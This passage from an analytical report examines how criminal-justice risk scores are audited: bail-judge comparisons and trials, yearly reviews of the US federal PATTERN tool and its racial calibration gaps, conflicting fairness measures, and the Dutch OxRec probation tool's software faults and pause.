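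- In a survey, they put more importance on demographic factors such as race. The better judges put more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

These differences suggest what training might cover, but they don't show that training would work. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study included only 62 judges, so the better group has about six people. The careers of a few judges are enough to produce a pattern like the one for law enforcement. The finding about performance is stronger because it rests on the outcomes of many cases. It also creates a problem for any court that wants to limit overrides, since a ban would stop both the harmful overrides and those by the few judges who improve on the algorithm.

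### The Public Safety Assessment experiment

Researchers ran a randomised trial to find out what happens when a court starts giving judges a score, which none of these studies shows. The trial covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor points system that some US courts use. Judges saw the assessment in only some of the cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the first field trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

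Judges who saw the assessment made decisions that matched its recommendations 70% of the time. This agreement rate doesn't measure the assessment's influence, since judges might have made the same decisions without it. Seeing the assessment did not significantly change how often judges were too lenient or too strict, as measured by whether defendants reoffended. This held for men and women and across racial groups.

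The trial is good evidence against a large improvement, but it could have missed a gain of two percentage points. If half the cases had the assessment and the outcomes occurred in about 30% of cases, as the review reports, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about four percentage points either way.

A further analysis of the assessment suggests one reason for the result. The assessment made more errors than judges working alone, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it, so a judge who followed it more closely might have done no better. The New York study seems to conflict with this finding, but it tested a model that can combine dozens of variables in complex ways, which a points system cannot. Evidence that one algorithm outperforms judges is therefore weak evidence that a different algorithm a court plans to buy will do so.

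Recommendations can still change decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased the number of lenient decisions by 50%. Albright suggests this is because judges who follow a recommendation to release someone get less of the blame if that person is later arrested for violence. If so, the wording of a recommendation may matter as much as the accuracy of the score behind it, and a court should log both the wording and the score.

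### Disagreement about what judges aim at

Each comparison identifies bad releases by missed court dates, new arrests or both. A judge may have other aims, such as keeping a parent with young children or letting a defendant keep a job. Where the law allows judges to weigh these aims, releasing a high-risk defendant can be a sound decision. An audit that counts only missed court dates will wrongly classify that decision as a mistake, an error economists call omitted payoff bias.

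Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because its legal aims are narrow. They say the same method could not show that judges make bad sentencing decisions, since a sentence also serves to punish and deter. They also checked several other aims a bail judge might have. Jailing the same number of New York defendants, but choosing them by their predicted risk of missing court, would have reduced new arrests by 11% and arrests for violent crime by 15%. Preventing the ranking from increasing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail barely reduced these gains, though error rates by race need a separate check. The data did not include information about defendants' jobs or families.

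For those aims, the researchers relied on a 1981 experiment in which eight of 16 Philadelphia judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Their decisions matched the guidelines more often than the other judges' decisions did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. But Albright's work offers another explanation, that judges follow official advice because it protects them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the judges' original decisions were wrong.

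Rambachan later reanalysed the New York data while assuming less about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting risk. Using an algorithm only where such errors occur gave better results than leaving those decisions to judges. Using it for every decision gave better or worse results depending on how one weighs jail against missed court dates. The evidence that some judges misjudge risk is therefore stronger than the evidence for using an algorithm in every case.

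Rearrest can also be a misleading measure, because many offences never lead to an arrest. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two districts commit a new offence, but police catch half of them in one district and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are 15% and 7.5%, and an auditor would conclude that judges in the first district had released people who were twice as likely to reoffend. Missed court dates are a better measure because courts record them without relying on the police. But the record doesn't show whether a person fled or was in custody elsewhere, like the man in Harris County.

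### Checking judges against each other

A court can also audit decisions for consistency, which requires no data on outcomes and so avoids the problem of selective labels. Manchanda and colleagues studied 22,361 cases that 21 Harris County magistrates decided between 2020 and 2025. In each case, the magistrate either granted a personal bond or set an amount to pay. The researchers looked for short sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant was under a certain age or had an earlier warrant, whose answers would reproduce each magistrate's decisions.

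For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a set of questions no more than five deep matched at least 85% of the decisions left after the researchers removed the cases that none of the well-fitting sets could explain. The removed cases were about 18% of the total. Matching 85% of the remaining 82% is only about 70% of all decisions, so the 85% figure makes the magistrates look more predictable than they are.

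The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the removed cases and traced every one to an error on the form, charges in another county, or details from the hearing that the database lacked. The paper treats all three as noise. Form errors are noise, and the county could fix them, but magistrates hold hearings to learn details that are not in the file, so responding to those details may be good judgment.

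The magistrates were much more consistent with themselves than with each other. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time. Different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, compared with roughly 50% expected from guessing. Some disagreements followed a clear pattern. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases.

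The study has no data on who later missed court, so it can't show which of the two magistrates is right about young defendants. The county could still ask both to explain how they treat age, and compare their answers with the reasons they write on the forms.

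## Yearly review of the US federal prison risk score

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Department of Justice to create a risk score for federal prisoners and to check it every year. The audits of bail decisions, by contrast, were voluntary, and no court had to act on their findings. The Federal Bureau of Prisons has used the score, called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), since January 2020. The yearly reviews led the department to correct errors in the score's points and weights. They also showed that people of different races with the same score reoffend at different rates, a problem the department had not corrected by August 2024.

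### From points to days of credit

PATTERN predicts two outcomes within three years of release. General recidivism is any return to federal custody or any new arrest, leaving out traffic offences other than drunk driving. Violent recidivism is a new arrest for a violent act. Men and women have separate points tables for each outcome, which makes four tools. The points appear in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). (The institute is the department's research agency.)

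Suppose a 40-year-old man is in prison for a nonviolent offence. On the general tool, he gets 21 points for his age and 24 for his criminal record, and loses 2 for finishing high school. His total of 43 puts him in the medium category, which runs from 40 to 54. If he completes residential drug treatment, he loses 4 points and drops to the low category. Turning 41 would automatically take off 7 points. Among men released in the 2019 fiscal year, ageing accounted for 32% of the average fall in the general score during their time in prison.

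The four categories are minimum, low, medium and high, and the higher-risk of a prisoner's two results determines their category. Prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes. Those in the minimum and low categories earn 5 more if their risk does not rise over two consecutive assessments. Over a year of continuous participation, they would earn about 180 days instead of 120. Whether a prisoner is rated low or medium also influences decisions about early release to community supervision. Some offences disqualify a prisoner, and 57% of the men and 88% of the women in the 2019 group could have earned the extra days.

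### Who carries out the review

The Act requires the Attorney General to review, validate and publish the system every year. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), each review must test the tool statistically and check that it responds to things prisoners can change. It must also compare recidivism among prisoners with similar classifications to find unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. Under the U.S. Code's *Duties of the Attorney General*, the Attorney General must consult certain officials and an independent committee of experts.

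The institute hired two consultants for the work, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, neither of whom had helped to build PATTERN. Their independence is limited because the institute that pays them and the Bureau that uses the score belong to the same department. A department library describes *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) as the first external validation, but Labrecque and Hester are the department's own reviewers.

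The institute published reviews in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. The last two gaps were 15 and 17 months, so the reviews had become less than yearly. The institute promised another in its August 2024 review, but these four reviews can't show whether the department is meeting its duty in 2026.

### Wrong points and wrong weights

For the January 2021 review, the consultants read the developers' data and code and found enough errors to postpone testing PATTERN's predictions. The Bureau's scoring sheets had the wrong points for three items and one wrong cut-off. For example, a woman with the longest type of criminal record got 20 points on the violent tool instead of 10, and 20 was enough to reach the medium category.

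The developers had also made mistakes in preparing the data used to set the weights. They had counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day of work in prison industries as a separate work programme. When the consultants corrected the data and refitted the models, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

They then scored 130,669 people in custody with both sets of weights. The corrected weights put 14,170 of them in a different risk category. Of these, 5,478 crossed the line between low and medium risk, with 2,893 moving down and 2,585 moving up. Correcting the tool would therefore help some prisoners, while others would lose their extra credits.

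The review initially said that the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people. The institute later reduced this to the 1,745 affected by the errors on the scoring sheets, because the Attorney General had not approved the new weights. It said the errors had not affected anyone's credits, since the pandemic had prevented prisoners from taking part in programmes. But the Bureau had also used the score, among other factors, to choose people for home confinement during the pandemic, and the review doesn't estimate how many of those decisions the errors affected.

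### Mistakes in scoring by hand

More errors came from staff than from the scoring sheets. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (December 2021) describes a comparison between the categories staff worked out by hand and those a program calculated from the Bureau's records. The two categories differed for more than 20% of prisoners. Staff had entered only the final category in the computer, so the Bureau had to collect paper forms to find out what had gone wrong. Mistakes were most common on complicated items, such as disciplinary reports and courses.

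The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021. Automation prevents errors by individual staff, but any mistake in the rules affects everyone. In August 2024, one mismatch remained between the Bureau's scoring and the consultants' validation of the tool. The Bureau counts prisoners on the waiting list for a high-school equivalency course as enrolled, which lowers their score by one to three points, but the consultants did not count them as enrolled.

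### How well the rebuilt tool predicts

For the December 2021 review, the consultants rebuilt PATTERN as version 1.3, using data on 150,592 people released in fiscal years 2009 to 2013. They tested it on 155,061 people released over the next four years, and the AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.79. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) used data on 37,874 people released in 2018 and found AUCs of 0.76 to 0.78. For the 40,293 people released in 2019, the AUCs were 0.75 to 0.78.

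The categories also separate people clearly. In the 2019 group, general recidivism was 10% among minimum-risk men, 31% at low risk, 59% at medium risk and 78% at high risk. Violence is harder to predict. Of the men rated medium or high risk by the tool for violent recidivism, 68% had no new arrest for violence within three years.

Everyone in these tests left prison before the Bureau started using PATTERN, so the consultants reconstructed their scores from old records. Selective labels are less of a problem than in bail decisions, since most prisoners are eventually released. But once the score influences release dates and programmes, it may change who reoffends, as a sepsis alert can change who develops sepsis. The review promised in August 2024 would be the first to include people scored in custody, though the pandemic may have changed releases and arrests during the period it covers.

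### The same score, different rates of rearrest

The January 2021 review had repeated an earlier claim that PATTERN "appeared to be well-calibrated" across racial groups. The evidence was its similar AUCs across those groups, but an AUC measures ranking, not calibration. The December 2021 review ran a more suitable test by comparing how often people of different races with the same score reoffended. The rates differed, as they also did in the data the developers had used to build the original tool.

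The table shows, in percentage points, how much each group's general recidivism rate differed from that of white people of the same sex with the same score.

| Fiscal year of release | Black men | Hispanic men | Native American men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | −0.5 | −2.1 | +13.7 | −5.8 |
| 2016 | −2.1 | −3.6 | +15.3 | −7.1 |
| 2017 | −3.0 | −3.2 | +14.1 | −6.4 |
| 2019 | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −7.9 |

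A minus sign means PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk compared with that of white people. The first figure for Black men could be due to chance, but the later ones could not. The gap for Black men grew while the AUCs hardly changed, as also happened at the veterans' hospitals.

The published counts for 2019 show what the gaps mean for the categories. These are the shares of men who reoffended:

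| Category on the general tool | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

Native American men rated low reoffended about as often as Black men rated medium, yet only the low rating can bring extra credits. Missing records may partly explain this. The December 2021 review notes that tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest data to the national system until recently, so some Native American prisoners' arrest histories may look shorter than they are.

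The problem is also worse than the average gaps suggest near the line between low and medium risk, where a few points matter most. Among women released in 2014 and 2015 who scored at that line, about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with about 44% of Black and Hispanic women.

The categories have a more similar meaning for men and women. In the 2019 group, 34% of low-risk women and 31% of low-risk men reoffended, as did 70% of high-risk women and 78% of high-risk men. The error rates differ much more. The general tool put 64% of the women who went on to reoffend in the minimum or low category, compared with 30% of the men who did.

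### How long the repairs took

In April 2022, the Attorney General adopted version 1.3 and raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on both general tools, partly to reduce racial disparities in who qualifies for extra credits. On the women's tool, medium now starts at 39 points instead of 35. Among men who did not reoffend, 50% of Black men and 24% of white men in the 2017 group were rated medium or high under the old cutoff. In the 2019 group, under the new cutoff, the rates were 41% and 19%. Both rates fell, but the rate for Black men was still about twice as high. With the higher cutoff, the tool also missed more of the men who did reoffend. Some of these changes may also come from differences between the two groups of prisoners.

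| Problem | Reported | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong points on the scoring sheets | January 2021 | Rescoring due by 28 February 2021 | About a month |
| Wrong weights | January 2021 | Version 1.3, April 2022 | 15 months |
| Mistakes in hand scoring | December 2021 | Automation, August 2021 | Fixed before publication |
| Racial disparities in who qualifies | December 2021 | New cut-offs, April 2022 | 4 months, for a partial fix |
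| Waiting lists counted as enrolment | March 2023 | None by August 2024 | Over 17 months |
| Different recidivism at the same score | December 2021 | Still under study in August 2024 | Over 32 months |

The reviews caught the scoring errors about a year after the Bureau began using PATTERN, whereas faults in a Dutch probation score without periodic review went unnoticed from 2018 to 2025. The gaps between racial groups are harder to fix than the errors the department corrected, which had one correct fix, because equal treatment has more than one definition and the definitions conflict. The Act requires the department to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible" but does not specify which disparity takes priority.

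### Why measures of fairness conflict

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Both claims could be true because ProPublica and Northpointe used different measures, and the Black defendants had a higher rearrest rate overall.

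Suppose a score flags people as high risk in two groups of 100. In both groups, it flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. If 50 people reoffend in one group, the score flags 30 of them, along with 20 of the 50 who don't, which is a false-positive rate of 40%. If only 30 reoffend in the other group, the score flags 18 of them, along with 12 of the 70 who don't, which is a rate of about 17%.

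The general rule is

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, p the share of the group who reoffend, PPV the positive predictive value and TPR the sensitivity. The share of the group correctly flagged is p × TPR. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share wrongly flagged, and dividing that by 1 − p gives the FPR, the share of people who don't reoffend but are flagged. If p differs between two groups, they can't have the same PPV, TPR and FPR unless the score flags nobody wrongly or flags nobody who reoffends.

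PATTERN's violent tool shows how far the measures can diverge. These figures are for men released in 2019:

| | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest for violence within three years | 13% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 36% |
| False-positive rate | 29% | 47% |

At the same PATTERN score, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men to have a new arrest for violence. An auditor could conclude from this gap that PATTERN underestimates Black men's risk, but an auditor who instead compared false-positive rates would conclude that it treats them too harshly. A finding about whether PATTERN is fair to Black men therefore means little unless the auditor names the measure and explains why it suits the decision.

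### Calibration, equal errors or a different outcome

People who prefer calibration argue that a given score should correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending for everyone, so that prisoners who are equally likely to reoffend get the same credits. The National Institute of Justice gives this measure priority, and the Act's wording on recidivism among similarly classified prisoners also supports it. But calibrating PATTERN for each group could be hard to defend. According to the December 2021 review, matching white men's recidivism at each score would mean adding about 15 points to Native American men's general scores and subtracting 1.4 from Black men's. The Bureau would then be scoring people by race, and many Native American men would lose their low rating.

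Those who prefer equal error rates focus on prisoners who would not reoffend. Among men released in 2019 who did not reoffend, the general tool rated 41% of Black men medium or high risk, compared with 19% of white men. That rating can reduce an eligible prisoner's credit by up to five days a month. The formula shows that different reoffending rates explain only part of the gap. If white men had reoffended as often as Black men, with the same PPV and TPR, their false-positive rate would have been 25%. The rest of the gap comes from the tool's lower PPV and higher TPR for Black men. Overprediction contributes to this remainder, so supporters of calibration would also want to reduce some of the gap.

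The objection to equal error rates is that they can require a different cut-off for each race, so that two men with the same risk earn different credits. The Bureau could also equalise the rates without helping anyone, by wrongly flagging more white men.

A third position is that the score shouldn't use rearrest as its outcome because, as in the bail studies, arrests depend partly on policing. Calibration and equal error rates wouldn't correct for that, since both use the same arrest records. At meetings the department held in September 2022, participants from advocacy groups, universities and the legal profession recommended changes, including counting convictions instead of arrests. But convictions come later than arrests, leave out crimes that prosecutors don't pursue and can reflect bias in the courts.

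In September 2023, the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect reconviction data. Eleven months later, the institute still did not know when the data would be ready. The data would let reviewers test whether the gaps between racial groups shrink when reviewers count convictions. Until they have it, they can measure how well PATTERN predicts arrests and returns to custody, but not how much of each gap comes from policing.

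## A Dutch probation risk score whose faults went unnoticed from 2018 to 2025

In 2018, the three Dutch probation organisations adopted OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool), a score for predicting reoffending. The First Step Act requires annual tests of PATTERN, but no law required them for OxRec. In 2025, the Inspectorate of Justice and Security, which supervises the organisations, read the program's code and found that it had applied the wrong formulas from the start. The Inspectorate published its findings on 12 February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), and the organisations stopped using OxRec the same day.

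### From 13 answers to a court report

When a prosecutor or judge asks for advice about a suspect or convicted person, a probation worker interviews the person, consults the justice records and considers nine areas of life, such as housing, finances and friends. The worker then answers OxRec's 13 multiple-choice questions, which cover sex, age, length of detention, whether the offence was violent, earlier violent convictions, marital status, education, work, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

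Each answer has a weight. The program adds up the weights and converts the total into the person's chance of reoffending within one year and within two years. It does this separately for any offence and for violence. A two-year chance of any offence below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 49% as medium and 50% or more as high. For violence, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%.

The software copies the percentages and categories into the advice report. The client, the prosecutor and the judge all receive the results in an appendix, according to the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the organisations' public description of the tool. Staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec's estimates, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings.

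### Three faults in the software

The Inspectorate compared the program with the formula that OxRec's developers had published, and found three differences:

1. The program used the formula for detained people on people who had not been detained, and the other way round. This made the risk too low for the first group and too high for the second.
2. It treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained.
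3. It gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 in the prediction of general reoffending, instead of 0.571.

The version history, the code and the design document showed that all three dated from 2018.

The first two faults cancelled each other out for some people. The program classed a man who had spent four months in detention as not detained, but because the formulas were swapped, it then applied the formula for detained people, which was the right one. Correcting only the swap would have given him the wrong formula. The organisations corrected the swap in autumn 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's response to the findings. The ministry did not say whether they had also corrected the six-month rule.

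The drug fault was much smaller. OxRec is a Cox regression, a type of model in which a factor with weight w multiplies the reoffending rate by e^w. Drug misuse should have multiplied the rate by e^0.571 ≈ 1.77, but the software multiplied it by e^0.512 ≈ 1.67. For a drug user with a correct risk of 50%, the software would give about 48%. That difference could change "high" to "medium" only for people close to a cut-off.

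### Faults in the model itself

Even a perfect copy of the formula would have had weaknesses. Its developers derived the weights from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners released between 2001 and 2009. In 2025, Dutch probation staff used those weights to score prisoners, convicted people who had not gone to prison, and suspects who had not been convicted.

Before the launch, the organisations asked the developers to test OxRec using 2011 and 2012 data on 15,401 Dutch people. The Inspectorate reports that the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, so OxRec ranked Dutch people less reliably. One possible reason is that 11 of the 13 questions had changed meaning. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and caring for children.

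OxRec also greatly overestimated how many Dutch people would reoffend, so the developers multiplied every prediction by the same factor. This corrected the average but left the Swedish weights in place. Suppose the factor was 0.7 and the original model gave two people risks of 60% and 30%. Their new predictions would be 42% and 21%, so the first would still be twice the second. If the first person's prediction is higher because of drug misuse, for example, and drug misuse matters less in the Netherlands than in Sweden, multiplying both predictions by the same factor can't correct for that.

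Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, rejects the criticism that it relies on old Swedish data. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he points out that his team revised the model for Dutch prisoners and probation clients and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. He is right about the overall level of risk, but the Inspectorate's criticism still holds for the model's weights.

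The Dutch version also lacks two of the original model's 15 characteristics. One is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch test data did not include it, so the program scored everyone as if they did not have it, and staff had no way to enter it. OxRec therefore underestimated the risk of everyone with such an illness. The other is migration background, which the organisations left out because using it would have been direct discrimination. Instead, the program gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one.

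Replacing a missing characteristic with a constant works for a group average but makes nearly every individual prediction slightly wrong. The usual remedy is to re-estimate all the weights without the missing characteristics, since each weight depends on which other characteristics are in the model. The Inspectorate notes that the organisations could have done this before the launch, or later with the data they had collected since 2018.

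### What the simulation counted

The Inspectorate used a computer simulation to estimate the combined effect of the software faults and the two missing characteristics. It calculated the risk twice for each of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, first with the full published formula and then the way the probation software did.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
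|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Probability too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

For general reoffending, about 21% of the combinations were placed in the wrong category. A man whose correct risk was 52% might have appeared in court with a reported risk of 47% and the label "medium".

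These are percentages of combinations, not of people. An appendix to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* explains that the simulation included every possible combination and describes no weighting by how often each occurs among real clients. An elderly married woman with a high income and two years in detention therefore counts as much as a young unemployed man with a short sentence, although probation staff see far more people like him.

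This could reverse the finding that most errors were underestimates. Three of the four possible answers on detention are six months or more. If each answer appears equally often, 75% of the combinations describe people with long detentions, whose risk the swap lowered. Suppose that all the categories that were too low came from this group and all those that were too high came from the rest. The software would then have put 19% of the first group too low (14.4 / 75) and 27% of the second too high (6.7 / 25). If only 20% of real clients had long detentions, about 4% of clients would have got too low a category and 21% too high a one. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but because such a reversal is possible, nobody can tell from the simulation whether OxRec mostly understated or overstated the risk of the people it scored.

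The simulation may also have overrepresented severe mental illness. If it gave "yes" and "no" equal weight, half of its combinations included such an illness, whereas Fazel told NL Times that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have one.

The simulation also sets a standard that no lawful version of OxRec could meet. Its "correct" risk comes from the full formula, which includes the person's own migration background, so the effect of leaving this out counts as an error. This helps explain the Inspectorate's claim that OxRec has never given a correct prediction. The three software faults made no difference for a man with four months in detention, no drug problem and no severe mental illness, but his score was still slightly wrong by this standard because of the constant for migration background.

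The press release made the simulation's result sound worse. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) puts the share of wrong assessments at about a quarter. The Dutch text, as Security Management printed it, refers to a quarter of advice reports and attributes the errors to the swapped formulas. The simulation's figure was 21% of combinations, not reports, and it included the effect of the missing characteristics as well as the swap.

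Fazel thinks the Inspectorate overstated the problem. His team simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. The Inspectorate's figures imply an average error of about 5 points for general reoffending (0.75 × 4.9 + 0.25 × 6.2) and 0.9 points for violence (0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.8). His figure could therefore describe violence only, or a more realistic mix of people, but it isn't clear which from his published comments. Errors for some people can also be much larger than the average, and the Inspectorate found some of more than 15 points. Fazel adds that the developers had no part in building the Dutch software.

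The organisations could run the corrected program on the answers that staff have entered since 2018 to find out how many real people got the wrong category, and whether that category was too high or too low.

### Checks that would have caught the faults

The validation before launch tested the published formula, so it could not reveal errors in the software that applied it. After launch, nobody was responsible for the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations, which had too few software tests and no schedule for revalidating OxRec.

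Staff were unlikely to notice either. The swapped formulas still produced believable percentages, the screen did not show how much each answer had contributed, and probation workers often never learn whether a client reoffends.

Three simple checks would have found most of the problems, though each would have missed some.

| Fault | Test cases against the published formula | Yearly calibration for everyone | Yearly calibration by subgroup |
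|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Found at once | Could miss it | Found |
| Short detentions misclassified | Found only after someone corrects the swap | Missed | Found only after someone corrects the swap |
| Wrong weight for drug misuse | Found at once | Probably missed | Found only with thousands of drug users |
| Severe mental illness always absent | Found, if the tester uses the full list of characteristics | Probably missed | Found, if diagnoses are available |
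| Weights from Swedish prisoners | Missed | Partly found | Found where the weights fit a group badly |

Test cases take the least work of the three. A tester calculates the risk of a few imaginary people by hand, enters their details in the program and compares the results. Two people who differ only in whether they have been detained for a year would have exposed the swap. Adding a drug problem to one of them would have exposed the wrong weight. The man with four months in detention would have passed the test, so testers should repeat every case after each repair. The Inspectorate recommends checking the software again after any change.

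The organisations could have begun yearly calibration checks in 2019, when the first one-year predictions had run their course. But an overall check might have missed the swap, as this invented example shows:

| | People | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 1,000 | 350 | 400 |
| Not detained | 1,000 | 310 | 260 |
| Total | 2,000 | 660 | 660 |

The total is exactly right, although the predictions for both groups are wrong. Checking each group separately reveals the error but not its cause. The same gap could appear if Swedish weights fit Dutch prisoners poorly, or if probation supervision had prevented some offences, much as prompt treatment can make a correct sepsis alert look wrong. An auditor would still have to read the code or run test cases to find the cause.

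### Agreement in 78% of cases

In 2023 and 2024, probation workers' final risk category matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. The Inspectorate says this can't show what workers would have decided without the score. The same limit applies to the bail judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment.

Other evidence suggests that the score had some influence:

- The software showed workers the result and then immediately asked for their final judgement, which makes it likely that the number influenced their answer.
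- Workers who disagreed had to give reasons, while those who agreed could adjust their own estimate.
- A training podcast told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin.
- Of the five workers the Inspectorate interviewed, some said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate, or that it sometimes decided a doubtful case. Others said that they could certainly depart from it.
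- A study by VU Amsterdam in 2021 found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on the final judgement. For violence, OxRec mattered more than any other factor. The researchers still concluded that it was not decisive.

The study is the best of this evidence because it covers actual judgements. But a strong link between those judgements and the score doesn't prove that the score changed any of them, since probation workers consider many of the same facts that go into OxRec.

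The probation organisations say OxRec lets workers check a judgement they have already formed. Their entry in the Algorithm Register says that the outcome does not steer the final assessment and that colleagues discuss cases. They also argue that a professional with a score does better than a professional alone. That may be true when the score works as intended, but research on such scores can't justify relying on one with swapped formulas.

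Staff agreed even more often, in 82.1% of cases, with three other scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The Inspectorate found no software faults in these, but two have no known validation on Dutch offenders. The third, STATIC-99R, has labels that can mislead, because its "high" category starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while OxRec's starts at 50% for general reoffending. Staff see the points for each question and the label, but not the percentage.

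### What happened to advice and sentences

The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid acknowledges in its *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that probation staff's advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. But the Inspectorate did not examine how OxRec's errors affected that advice, or how prosecutors and judges used it, so nobody knows whether the errors made anyone's sentence longer or shorter.

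The ministry says it is impossible to establish afterwards whether workers would have given different advice, because the advice rests on human judgement that nobody can reconstruct. In March 2026, State Secretary Van Bruggen also told parliament that she knew of no case in which an algorithm had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavy sentence (*Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026). Her answer offers little reassurance, because nobody had looked for such cases.

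The ministry is right about individual cases, but auditors could still estimate the average effect. People with OxRec scores of 49% and 50% have almost the same risk, but the first group appears in the report as medium risk and the second as high risk. If probation workers recommended stricter conditions much more often for the second group, the label was influencing their advice. Auditors could combine the size of that difference with a count of real clients who got the wrong label to estimate roughly how many pieces of advice the faults changed. Effects on sentences would be harder to measure, because judges also weigh the offence and many other factors.

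### Neighbourhood and income as stand-ins for origin

OxRec has no question about a person's origin, but the answers to two of its questions may reveal it indirectly. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, and 600 people in the first and 100 in the second have a migration background. If a program adds two points of risk for living in the first district, people with a migration background get 1.7 extra points on average and everyone else gets 0.6, even though the program has no data on anyone's origin.

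The probation organisations replied that OxRec contains no ethnic variables, and the minister at the time said that the neighbourhood score measures social and economic status. Neither reply addresses Van Dijck's point that status and origin can be correlated. The Inspectorate found that the organisations had taken no steps since then to measure or reduce possible discrimination.

In its standards for risk profiling, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An organisation may use such a variable only if it shows, among other things, that the variable makes the predictions substantially better, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The Inspectorate concluded that OxRec did not meet these conditions, which makes its use unlawful under the institute's standards. The Inspectorate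 did not measure whether OxRec treated people with a migration background worse.

The organisations had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changes the predicted chance by only 0 to 2 points on average. But if so, it can hardly improve the predictions substantially. Nobody has published a similar figure for income.

Van Bruggen is more cautious. She told parliament that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically linked to reoffending and that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. The organisations will remove a variable only if they find that the distinction it makes is unjustified. To find out, they could estimate the weights again without neighbourhood and income, then compare the AUC and calibration of both versions for people with and without a migration background. They should do the same for any new version that keeps the two variables,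 because once migration background is no longer in the model, their new weights could absorb part of its effect and make them stronger stand-ins for it than before.

### Seven months from warning to pause

The Inspectorate warned the organisations' directors in July 2025, and the ministry heard about the findings in mid-2025. The pause began about seven months later. At the usual rate, staff would have used OxRec about 25,000 times in those months, including some after the swap was corrected.

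In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), another exchange in parliament, Van Bruggen defended the delay. She said a pause affects the daily work of many people and that the organisations first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of their advice. The Inspectorate had recommended a temporary stop if the organisations could not correct the software quickly, though it had not studied how a stop would affect their work. Warning judges and prosecutors that the scores were faulty would have taken less preparation than replacing the scores.

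During the pause, workers assess the risk of reoffending without OxRec, and a colleague may review the result. The three scores for sexual offences remain in use. The organisations are repeating the Dutch validation and plan to bring OxRec back after checking the whole program and making the improvements the Inspectorate recommended. The ministry promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

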